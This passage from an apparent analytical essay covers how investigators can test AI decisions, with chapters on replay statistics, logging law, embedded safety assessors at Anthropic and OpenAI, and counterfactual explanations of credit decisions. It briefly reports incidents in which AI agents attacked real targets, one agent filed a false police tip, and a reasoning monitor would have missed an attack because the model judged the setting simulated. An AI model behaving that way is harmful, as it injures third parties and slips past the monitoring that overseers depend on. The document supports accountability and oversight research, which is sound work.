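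An investigator therefore has to estimate how often each outcome occurs, including outcomes that never appear in the runs she sees. If an outcome's true rate is p, the chance of not seeing it in n separate runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the bank says its new model doesn't refuse people like this applicant, and offers 25 replays with no refusals. If the true refusal rate were 20%, the chance of this result would be 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%, so she can rule that rate out. She can't rule out a rate of 5%, because the chance would then be 0.95²⁵, or about 28%.

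By convention, the cutoff is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no cases in n runs falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than a couple of dozen runs, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Runs without the outcome | Highest true rate still possible, at 95% confidence |
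|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 25 | about 11% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |

So a single clean replay rules out almost nothing. The bank's 25 clean replays rule out more, but if the bank handles 10,000 applications like this one, it could still refuse about 1,100 of them.

The calculation also helps check whether the record is complete. The model refused this applicant once, so the true refusal rate can't be zero. If 25 replays produce no refusal, the original refusal may have been an unlikely result. If 300 replays produce none, an incomplete record is the more likely explanation, and the investigator should ask about missing instructions or a different model version.

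This assumes that the runs are independent and that the investigator sees all of them. A bank that ran 200 replays and handed over only the 25 clean ones would have shown nothing. To test a stated reason, she also needs a second set of runs with one fact changed, so that she can compare the rates in the two sets. The UK AI Security Institute did this when it replayed an incident from July 2026.

### What the law requires providers to keep

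Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to record events automatically while they operate. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's developer and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The developer must also keep technical documentation for ten years, which describes the system but doesn't include a working copy of it.

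These duties don't guarantee that an investigator can replay a decision. Article 12 concerns events that help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working. It specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include when the system was used, which database it searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. A bank using a credit system could arguably comply with a log that shows the model ran at 10:42 and recommended a refusal but omits the instructions and the reasoning text. Six months is also short for an applicant who complains to the bank, then to a regulator, and then goes to court.

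As adopted, the logging duties apply to credit and hiring systems from 2 August 2026. But they are all in Chapter III, so the European Commission's proposed postponement would cover them. A bank therefore had to log a refusal in the autumn of 2026 only if the postponement had not become law by then.

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to keep a consumer's application and any other recorded information it used to evaluate her for 25 months after notifying her of the decision. This covers the input well, probably including the credit report, but it doesn't expressly require the lender to keep the model.

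### How a search of the records can miss things

Keeping every record makes it harder to find the relevant ones. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents and reported them that month.

Anthropic's own review missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had been in a hurry and had relied on an AI agent for the search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the transcripts, one of which contained the incident, in August while assembling files for METR, an outside organization.

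Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. The first search failed because it never looked at the right files, and the wider search fixes that. But the new search may still overlook incidents in the files it scans. The only evidence of how often this happens is that it caught all four known incidents, which by the formula above is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. The true rate could be even higher, because incidents that people have already found are probably easier to find.

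It also matters who reads the transcripts, because an automated search can accept the explanation that an investigator is trying to check. Anthropic tested a separate monitoring tool that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The tool judged from the model's written reasoning that the surroundings were simulated and that nobody was being harmed.

### Assessors inside the companies

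Few outsiders can demand such records from the companies that build the most advanced models. Most rely on agreements with the companies, and by late 2026 two of those companies had agreed to let assessors work on their premises.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, but evaluators can examine this material and publish their conclusions. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

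OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the choices but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

| Assessor | What it can examine | What it can check | Limits on publication |
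|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and data; staff interviews | Whether the company's public claims match its internal evidence | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Whether OpenAI's tests and monitors missed misbehaviour | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
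| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and flagged behaviour; approved staff | Whether models work against their developers, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected tests; many past transcripts | Whether OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
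| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals | What is happening inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

METR's first major report under the Anthropic arrangement concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a METR presence of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with around fifteen interviews and no payment from Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't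 discuss.

Readers of that report can't verify its conclusion themselves, so they have to rely on METR, which could. This is better than relying on Anthropic, since METR saw the evidence and has less reason to flatter the company. METR also hasn't always agreed with Anthropic. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the private version of Anthropic's public report and extensive internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

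METR had much less to work with in earlier reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who have only a report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they can't verify its facts.

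The terms at OpenAI are more restrictive. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls Transluce's six weeks of access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people for four months, and a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that OpenAI also wanted a chance to fix problems before assessors published them.

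The rules on talking to staff probably matter most to an investigator. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

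OpenAI's assessors therefore have the least access to internal communications, the kind of evidence that discredited Ross's stated reason in the census case. They can test a model's behavior more easily than they can check the company's statements about it.

None of these standing arrangements is designed to settle a dispute over one decision. A separate agreement, under which METR is investigating Anthropic's four incidents, comes closest. It gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, and METR needs Anthropic's consent to extend it, though Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary.

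### Does accountability depend on scrutiny?

All these arrangements assume that investigators have something to read. In *Suspicious Minds*, a Lawfare article from November, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not sacrifice the ability to scrutinise their systems to make them more capable. They start from the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that one of Anthropic's agents submitted to a police department.

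The last record on the list, the model's reasoning text, could disappear. Language models currently do much of their reasoning in words, but developers could build models that do more of it in activations, without writing it down. A company could then keep complete logs and still have no reasoning text to give an investigator. She could replay the decision with different facts, but would have far fewer clues about which ones to change.

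The best objection is that courts often hold companies accountable without knowing why something went wrong. A manufacturer that sells a car with faulty brakes can owe compensation to the people it injures, even if nobody works out how the fault arose. Lawmakers could likewise make AI companies pay for any damage their agents do. This would give the companies a strong incentive to make their systems safe, and society wouldn't have to give up more capable models for reasoning text that may be false anyway.

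The argument for a rule that companies must pay for harm is fairly persuasive for break-ins, because the victims can usually show what the agent did. It is much weaker for a borrower who was refused a loan. Lenders may refuse people, and whether a refusal is unlawful often depends on the reason, as it now does in a discrimination claim under Regulation B. The rule doesn't help her if she can't show that the refusal was wrongful.

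Written reasoning can help an investigator even when it is misleading. In July, Anthropic reported, based on what the models had written, that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, the company withdrew the claim and admitted that it should not have relied on the models' own statements. It had since rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Although the written reasoning had misled Anthropic, it had also provided a specific claim to test, and the complete transcripts made the test possible.

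## Testing a reason by changing the facts of the case

An investigator who has an applicant's file and the version of the model that scored it can submit the file again with one fact changed and see whether the result changes. She can then check the bank's stated reason against the result, but only as far as the reason implies what the result should be, and refusal letters tend to be too vague to imply much.

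Suppose the bank has moved to a new formula, with money in thousands of dollars:

Score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 10 × years in current job − 10 if the bank has flagged the postcode as risky

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50. One applicant earns 45, owes 15, has been in her job for a year and lives in a flagged postcode. She scores 90 − 45 + 10 − 10 = 45, so the bank refuses her. The investigator can't see the formula but can submit files and read the scores.

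### Turning a reason into a prediction

"We refused you because of your debt" implies that the applicant would have got the loan with less debt. The bank needs to say how much less. With a debt of 14 she scores 48 and still fails, while with 13 she scores 51 and passes. If the bank never has to name a figure, its claim is almost impossible to refute, because a large enough change in nearly any factor would have got her the loan. An income of a million would get almost anyone a loan, but low income isn't the reason for every refusal. The investigator should therefore get the figure from the bank before running any tests.

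If the claim "Your postcode played no part" is true, the score should stay at 45 when only the postcode changes. Removing the postcode flag raises the score to 55, so the claim is false.

This test needs more care if the investigator sees only decisions, not scores. A second applicant scores 30 and would score 40 without the postcode flag, so the bank would refuse her either way. To find out whether the model uses the postcode, the investigator can first raise her income by 9, which brings her score up to 48, and then remove the flag. The decision then changes from refusal to acceptance, which proves that the model uses the postcode, even though it made no difference to her original result.

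"Your debt was the main reason" predicts that debt mattered more than its rivals, but "more" could mean several things. Debt takes 45 points off the first applicant's score and the postcode takes off only 10, so in that sense debt comes first. But nearly everyone has some debt. The bank could instead compare her with a typical applicant, as one of the methods that US credit rules accept does. Suppose a typical applicant earns 46, owes 14, has two years in her job and lives in an unflagged postcode. The investigator can give the refused applicant each of these values in turn:

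| Single change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 45 to 46 | 47 | Refused |
| Debt from 15 to 14 | 48 | Refused |
| Years in job from 1 to 2 | 55 | Accepted |
| Postcode flag removed | 55 | Accepted |

Now debt comes third, and the bank's claim fails. Both comparisons are reasonable, so the bank shouldn't be free to choose between them after seeing the results.

A real reason can also fail the simplest test, which is to change one factor and see whether the decision changes. A third applicant differs from the first only in earning 42, and so scores 39. Cutting her debt to 13 raises her score to 45, and removing the flag instead raises it to 49. The bank refuses her in both cases, but with both changes she scores 55 and passes. An investigator who tried the changes one at a time and looked only at the decisions would wrongly conclude that neither factor mattered.

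With a language model, each of these comparisons needs a batch of runs on either side.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) turned this kind of test into a way of explaining decisions. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to a different decision if everything else in the file had stayed the same. For example, a bank that refused a loan to someone earning £30,000 might tell them that £45,000 would have been enough.

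The idea comes from philosophers' work on knowledge. One way to explain someone's belief is to find a fact without which she wouldn't hold it. The fact doesn't have to be a good reason for the belief. If she trusts people because they are Capricorns, their star sign explains her trust.

To find a counterfactual, software searches for the altered file x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

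Here x is the applicant's real file, f(x′) is the score the model gives to the altered file, and y′ is the score she needed, which was 50. The squared term is a penalty for missing that target. The last term, d(x, x′), measures how far the altered file is from the real one. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts compared with the distance. If λ is tiny, leaving the file alone gives the lowest total, even with the penalty. So the software finds the best x′, raises λ and searches again, until the altered file scores close enough to the target. Training a model involves a similar search, but it holds the files fixed and adjusts the model's weights.

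The result depends heavily on how the software measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = the sum, over every factor k, of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To calculate it for income, the bank finds the median income, works out how far each applicant's income is from it, and takes the median of those distances. Dividing each change by the MAD for that variable puts dollars and years on a common scale, so a change counts as small if applicants often differ by that much.

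Suppose the MAD is 10 for income, 5 for debt and 1 for years in the job. If each figure must be a whole number, raising the applicant's income to 48 is a change of 3/10, or 0.3 MADs. Cutting her debt to 13 is a change of 2/5, or 0.4, and a second year in the job is a change of 1. The income change is the smallest, so the bank writes to her about her income. If its customers' incomes were more alike, with a MAD of 6, the same change in income would be 0.5 MADs and the letter would be about her debt, even though the formula that refused her would be the same.

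The distance formula fails for the postcode if fewer than half of the applicants live in flagged postcodes. The median value is then no flag, and most applicants match it, so the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. The bank has to choose its own distance for a change of postcode, and if that distance is above 0.3, the search will change income instead. The letter will leave out the postcode, even if nobody at the bank meant to hide it.

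Adding up absolute differences also tends to put the whole change into one or two factors, which makes the letter easy to read. Straight-line distance, which squares the differences, spreads the change across every factor that counts. For this applicant, with no rescaling, the nearest passing file has $47 more income, $70 less debt, about three more months in the job and a postcode that is 77% flagged. No bank could send her that explanation, but it is much more useful to an investigator because it includes the postcode. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, proved that if a model compares a weighted sum with a pass mark, and the provider answers honestly, one counterfactual of this kind shows whether a given factor has any weight.

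Wachter and colleagues found the same oddity with real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, college grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to produce models biased against Black students. Then they looked for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With straight-line distance, the search assigned students fractional and negative values for race. After they allowed only the two real values and switched to the MAD-based distance, the two Black students would have needed a different exam score and to be white, according to the explanations, while the three white students would have needed only a different exam score.

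So race mattered to this model, but most of the explanations didn't show it. Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the result depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. To find systematic bias, they recommend large-scale statistics over explanations of individual decisions.

### What one query settles

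Suppose the bank writes, "You would have passed with a debt of 13." The investigator submits the file with that debt, gets a score of 51 and confirms that the change would have reversed this decision. She could not have learned this from a letter that just said "excessive debt".

She doesn't know whether it was the smallest change that would have worked. A debt of 13.3 would have been enough. With a complicated model, the search can also get stuck on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points.

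She also doesn't know whether the bank has left out something decisive. Another bank might ignore postcodes and have a pass mark of 60. It would score this applicant at 55 and refuse her, but with a debt of 13 she would score 61 and pass. Both banks could send the same letter, and the same query would not contradict either one, even though only the first bank counts her address against her.

She also can't assume that the bank treats other people's debts the same way. Suppose its model multiplies debt by 3 in flagged postcodes but by 1 elsewhere. This applicant would still score 45, and she would still pass if her debt were 13, but someone with an otherwise identical file in an unflagged postcode would score 85.

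### Paired cases and sweeps

The investigator can close some of these gaps by submitting pairs of files that are identical except for one factor. A single pair with different results proves that the factor matters. Showing that a factor doesn't matter takes far more work. For pairs drawn at random, Yadav and colleagues' formula amounts, at 95% confidence, to the same rule of three that applies to clean replays. If the postcode flag changes the decision in 4% of pairs, the investigator needs about 75 pairs to be fairly sure of finding one in which it does.

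The investigator can detect the flag's effect much more easily by choosing the pairs herself than by drawing them at random. The flag is worth 10 points, so it can only change the decision for people near the pass mark. The refused applicant is one of them, so a single pair built from the applicant's file reveals the effect. Random pairs are more useful for estimating how many other people the flag affects.

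A sweep changes every factor in turn. If the investigator can see scores, she needs only five queries to find the weight of every factor, provided the model is a simple sum. The original file scores 45. Adding 1 to income gives 47, taking 1 off debt gives 48, adding a year in the job gives 55, and removing the flag gives 55. She can check that the model is a simple sum by predicting the score for a combination of changes and then testing it. With a debt of 13 and no flag, the applicant should score 61. The applicant would score 87 under the model that counts debt differently in different postcodes, and the investigator would know that the factors interact.

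An investigator should also test each factor over its whole realistic range. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. From a single query at three years, she could wrongly infer that staying longer always helps.

Combinations of changes are harder to cover. Four factors, each either changed or not, give 15 possible sets of changes, and 20 factors give more than a million. This difficulty matters most in discrimination cases. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a rejected job applicant who would have got an interview as a white man, but not if only her race or only her sex had been different. An investigator who tested race and sex separately would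 clear the employer. No investigator can try every combination in a large model, so she has to begin with the factors that the law forbids and those she has reason to suspect. If she finds nothing, that result covers only the changes she tried.

### Factors that move together

Every test so far changes one fact and holds the others fixed, but in real life one fact rarely changes alone. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that she would have passed with an income of 48, and she finds a new job that pays that much. The bank's statement was true, but acting on it lowered her score from 45 to 41, because her time in the job dropped to zero. She would have needed a salary of 52.5 in the new job to pass. If she had stayed in her old job for another year without a raise, she would have passed with a score of 55.

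The example adapts one from Barocas and colleagues. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) make the general point in *Algorithmic Recourse* that people can learn from a counterfactual what situation they need to reach, but not how to reach it. They argue that advice should come from a causal account of how acting on one factor affects the others.

An investigator needs such an account less, because she is asking what the model did with an existing file. Changing the income figure while holding everything else fixed is the right way to find out whether the model used it. This test can still mislead her in two ways.

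First, she may describe a person who couldn't exist, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Models can behave erratically on such inputs. Wachter and colleagues compare their method with research on image recognition, where changes too small for people to notice can make a model mislabel a picture, apparently because the altered image falls slightly outside the range of real ones. If only an impossible file reverses the decision, the reversal is weak evidence of why the bank refused a real person.

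Second, a factor can affect a decision through a proxy, another factor that tends to go with it. Suppose the bank deletes the postcode flag and instead takes 10 points off applicants who opened their accounts at certain branches. Most people use a branch near home. If the investigator changes only the applicant's postcode, the score stays at 45, which is consistent with the bank's claim that her postcode played no part. Changing the branch as well raises the score to 55. Race is even harder to test because lenders' models often don't include it, so the investigator can't change it. Yadav and colleagues mention home postcodes as a possible proxy for race in loan decisions.

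She therefore has to decide which factors to change together, and she can't settle that with queries. She'll miss the proxy if she leaves the branch unchanged when she changes the postcode. Income also differs between neighbourhoods, but it affects whether someone can repay a loan, so if she changes it too, she'll blame the postcode for differences that a lender may legitimately consider. Comparing real applicants from flagged and unflagged areas doesn't avoid the choice, because those groups also differ in income. The best she can do is test the narrow and the broad versions and report both, so that a court can see how much of the difference depends on factors it considers acceptable.

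### Choosing among true explanations

The applicant's refusal has at least four true explanations, each based on changing a single factor. She would have passed with a debt of 13, an income of 48, another year in her job or an unflagged postcode. The bank decides which of these explanations to give her.

Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives providers a power that few people anticipated. They studied counterfactual explanations together with the lists of principal reasons that US lenders send out, since both pick a few factors from many. They identify four assumptions behind the belief that such explanations will be useful:

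1. A change in a factor corresponds to something the person can do. The new job shows how this goes wrong.
2. The spread of the data is enough to put different factors on a common scale. One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income, while another's might equate it with $10,000, and the two could then give the same person different explanations.
3. The explanation can ignore the rest of the person's life. Someone who needs better health insurance shouldn't stay in her job just because a lender likes long service.
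4. The model stays the same over time, moves in one direction as each factor changes, and gives only yes-or-no answers.

The third assumption concerns advice, and an investigator can mostly leave it aside. The fourth affects her directly, partly because she needs the original version of the model. It also matters because lenders set interest rates as well as accepting or refusing people. Suppose scores from 50 to 59 get an expensive loan and scores of 60 or more get a cheap one. The applicant would get the expensive loan with a debt of 13, but would need a debt of 10 to get the cheap one. The bank can choose which loan its explanation uses as the target, and it may prefer the more profitable one.

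Barocas and colleagues also warn that explanations that favour easy changes can hide the factors people can't change. Telling the applicant about her debt suggests that she could have avoided being refused.

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much choice providers have over which explanation to give. They trained two kinds of model on each of 40 datasets and explained the results with ten counterfactual methods and two others, producing 192,000 explanations. In one case, a model predicted that a 26-year-old woman earned less than $50,000 a year. Some methods changed her race or sex to reverse the prediction, while two changed only her capital gains. A provider who wanted to keep race out of the explanation could have done so by picking one of those two.

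On average, at least one counterfactual method left out any given factor more than 99% of the time. This figure overstates the problem because it includes factors that none of the methods mentioned. Still, 62% to 63% of factors appeared in at least one counterfactual, so roughly six in ten were in one explanation and missing from another. A provider could choose to disclose or hide these factors without saying anything false.

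One safeguard is to make the provider state its rule for choosing an explanation. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) define cherry-picking for a provider that has a set of methods for producing explanations and a rule for ranking them. The provider cherry-picks if it gives any explanation other than the one that ranks first. In their example, a lender named Bob says he prefers explanations that change as few factors as possible. He tells Alice that she needed a higher income and two more years of work. He doesn't tell her that being a man would have been enough, although that changes only one factor.

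Alice can show that Bob broke his rule by finding one better-ranked explanation, but to confirm that he followed it, she would have to check every explanation his methods could produce, which is usually impractical. The rule may also leave Bob too many explanations to choose from. In the case of the refused applicant, "fewest changes" wouldn't constrain the bank at all, because each of her four explanations involves one change. A provider can also look at the explanations first and then announce a respectable rule that ranks its favourite first. Hinns and colleagues found that even auditors who have the code and settings can only confirm that the stated procedure leads to the stated explanation, and can't tell what else the provider tried. They conclude that requiring providers to follow standard procedures would do more good than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

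That seems right if the aim is to prove that the bank chose its explanation in bad faith. An investigator usually has an easier task. She wants to know whether the postcode affected the decision, and if she can query the model herself, she can remove the postcode flag and see whether the decision changes. She doesn't need to know how the bank chose the explanation in its letter. The applicant can't run this test because she has only the letter.

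### Why counterfactuals are still useful

Barocas and colleagues list several reasons why counterfactuals appeal to companies. Counterfactuals work with a model of any complexity, keep most of it secret, give people something concrete, seem to satisfy the law, and don't require an employee to write anything. Most of these are conveniences for the provider. For an investigator, the better argument is that a counterfactual can be tested and found false. Anyone with access to the model can check "You would have passed with a debt of 13" by changing the debt to 13 and running the model again, but they can't check "Debt: 45% of the decision" this way, at least until someone has explained what the percentage means.

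*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) also argues for counterfactuals over scores for each factor's importance. In its case studies, changing a small set of factors was usually enough to explain a decision, even when the model used many, and finding such a set was much faster than calculating importance scores. The number of possible counterfactuals may grow exponentially with the number of factors, but the paper says that having several is not necessarily a problem because a provider can rank them by relevance. That gives the provider too much control in a dispute, since the two sides will disagree about what is relevant.

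Huang and Grote argue that someone challenging a decision should be able to rely on any true counterfactual that involves a forbidden factor, even if a smaller change to something else would also have reversed the decision. Suppose an employer rejects Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year's experience. If he would also have got it had he been white, he has grounds for a complaint, even if experience was the main reason. Similarly, if the law forbids the bank to use postcodes, the applicant's score of 55 without the flag is enough to justify a review, whatever the bank can show about her debt.

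They are less hopeful about the single counterfactual that providers normally send. One counterfactual may not reveal even a simple mistake. Suppose the applicant really owes 12, but a clerk typed 15. A letter saying that she would have passed with a debt of 13 would alert her to the error, but a letter about her income would not. As Huang and Grote say of a similar case, it is easier to show people the data on file and ask whether it's correct.

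Their main proposal is to let the affected person, rather than the provider, choose the changes and try several, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. She can then use facts that only she knows, such as a medical condition that might explain a poor result on a personality test. If she does not realise that the condition is relevant, the case worker can help her see that it is.

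Lenders will object that enough queries would reveal their model, and the five-query sweep supports this objection. Huang and Grote accept a limit on the number of queries, partly because the answers can reveal other people's personal information. They suggest that applicants either test their most plausible suspicions first or spread their queries over different kinds of factor. A limit makes sense for members of the public, who might share the formula or use it to game the system. The case for one is much weaker when the investigator is a regulator or a court's expert, who can be bound to secrecy and needs the extra queries to look for combinations of factors and proxies.

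## Checking explanations from a provider that may not be truthful

Paired cases and sweeps show how a model makes its decisions only if the provider answers every query honestly, using the same model it uses for real applicants. A provider with something to hide might not, and it can also give explanations that make the model look better than it is. Hinns and colleagues call this fairwashing when the aim is to make the model look fairer. They report that nobody can eliminate it completely, although there are several methods for detecting it. An investigator facing such a provider has to work out which of its statements she could recognize as false if they were.

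### Explanation tools when interests conflict

LIME and SHAP, the tools that Babic and Cohen criticise, both score the factors behind a single decision. LIME fits a weighted sum to altered copies of the case, and SHAP compares the case with a reference group. Anchors, a third well-known tool, released in 2018, looks for conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision. For a rejected job applicant, the output might be that the model rejects 95% of people with under two years' experience and a test score below 60. The provider normally runs the tool, because it has the model.

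*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanation tools suit situations where the people giving and receiving an explanation want the same thing. A company building a system to detect skin cancer works closely with the doctors who will use it, and both benefit if an explanation reveals a mistake. A bank and a borrower it has refused want different things. The borrower may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so the bank has a reason to pick one she can't contest. People learn to trust an expert whose explanations hold up over the years, but the borrower gets one explanation and may never deal with the bank again, so the bank has little reputation to protect with her.

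The bank can pick an explanation that suits it without lying, because explanation tools give it so many to choose from. Bordt and colleagues ran four of these tools on the same model and person. SHAP put a lot of weight on the first of 12 factors, while DiCE, a tool based on counterfactuals, gave the most weight to the ninth. In a credit risk dataset with 20 factors, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

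The provider also chooses the model. On diabetes data, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP gave different explanations for the two models, even for a patient on whom they agreed. The explanation also depends on the reference group. In a made-up example with two groups of people, comparing someone with everybody instead of with her own group moved almost all the credit from one factor to another.

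An investigator can reject an explanation tool whose output stays the same whatever the model does. Bordt and colleagues see no objective way to choose among the remaining tools. They compare this choice to asking which of two ways of grouping the same data is more correct, and conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision.

The ambiguity that makes some explanations impossible to verify is mostly about how to divide the credit among factors. An investigator can still ask whether a refused borrower would have got the loan without a flag on her postcode, because that question has a definite answer whichever tool the bank chooses.

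They advise an examiner who can query a system to ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly, with tests she designs herself. This seems right if she is looking for discrimination. It doesn't help her decide whether a lender gave someone its actual reasons, as US credit law requires, because then she has to test the explanation itself. Access to the source code and training data would let her confirm that the provider ran its tool properly, but not whether it had picked the right one.

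### What a single answer can show

Most people can't query the model. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares them to a man trying to enter a club. The bouncer turns him away because of the colour of his skin but tells him it's because of his white shoes. The man knows that he is wearing white shoes and that he was turned away, but he can't check whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes.

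Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a single answer from a remote system can't expose this kind of lie, even if the explanation has to fit both the person's details and the decision. Some legitimate rule will always fit one decision. They say users therefore can't trust Facebook's explanations of why they see a particular advertisement.

Comparing two decisions can expose a false explanation. If a bouncer says he turned a man away because of his white shoes, but then lets in someone else wearing white shoes, the shoes alone can't have been the reason. An "incoherent pair" is two cases that match in every factor the provider may legitimately use but get different decisions. Such a pair proves that the model used some other factor, because a model that used only the legitimate ones would treat both cases the same. Every model that uses a forbidden factor has at least one incoherent pair, and an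 investigator who could try every possible case would find it.

An incoherent pair is evidence against a provider even if the provider lies, because no single legitimate rule could have produced both answers. As with other paired tests, failing to find such a pair is much weaker evidence in the provider's favor. The investigator also needs a complete list of the legitimate factors. If the second man was on the guest list, for example, the bouncer had a legitimate reason to treat the two men differently. A language model's answers may also differ by chance.

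To see how often such pairs occur, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on data about 1,000 German bank customers. They then swapped values for factors such as age and sex among 50 test customers and counted how many predictions changed. Swapping the factor that records sex and marital status changed 0.27% of predictions, while swapping all four factors they considered discriminatory changed 4.25%.

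They calculate that a user would need to check 2,555 pairs in the first case and 160 in the second to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent one, but these figures correspond to 99.9% confidence. For 99%, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01 gives about 1,700 and 106 pairs. Even 106 is a lot for one customer, and a provider can limit how many queries it accepts from anyone.

### How many cases an audit needs

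People who have received decisions could pool their letters, perhaps with help from a charity. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many letters they would need to check the explanations. In the paper's set-up, the investigator receives a random sample of cases, with the decision and explanation for each, and can't choose the cases or ask further questions.

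A local explanation can be treated as a region around the case plus a simple rule that should match the model inside that region. With Anchors, the region is a box, such as two to four years' experience and a test score of 60 to 70, and the rule is that everyone in the box gets the same decision. LIME doesn't state a region, but its weighted sum holds only near the case, so it can be treated as a linear rule inside a small ball around it.

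Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs at a company that screens them with a model. One rejected applicant hears that the model rejects everyone in her box. The box contains 200 applicants, and the model accepted 30 of them, so the explanation is wrong for 15% of the people it covers. That share is its local loss. If f is the model, g the rule and R the region, then for a random applicant x′

local loss = Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R]

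The box covers 200 of 10,000 applicants, or 2%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call this fraction its local mass. A company could get a local loss of zero by shrinking the box until it contained only the rejected applicant, but the explanation would then just repeat the decision. The smallest local mass among all the company's explanations is the locality, λ.

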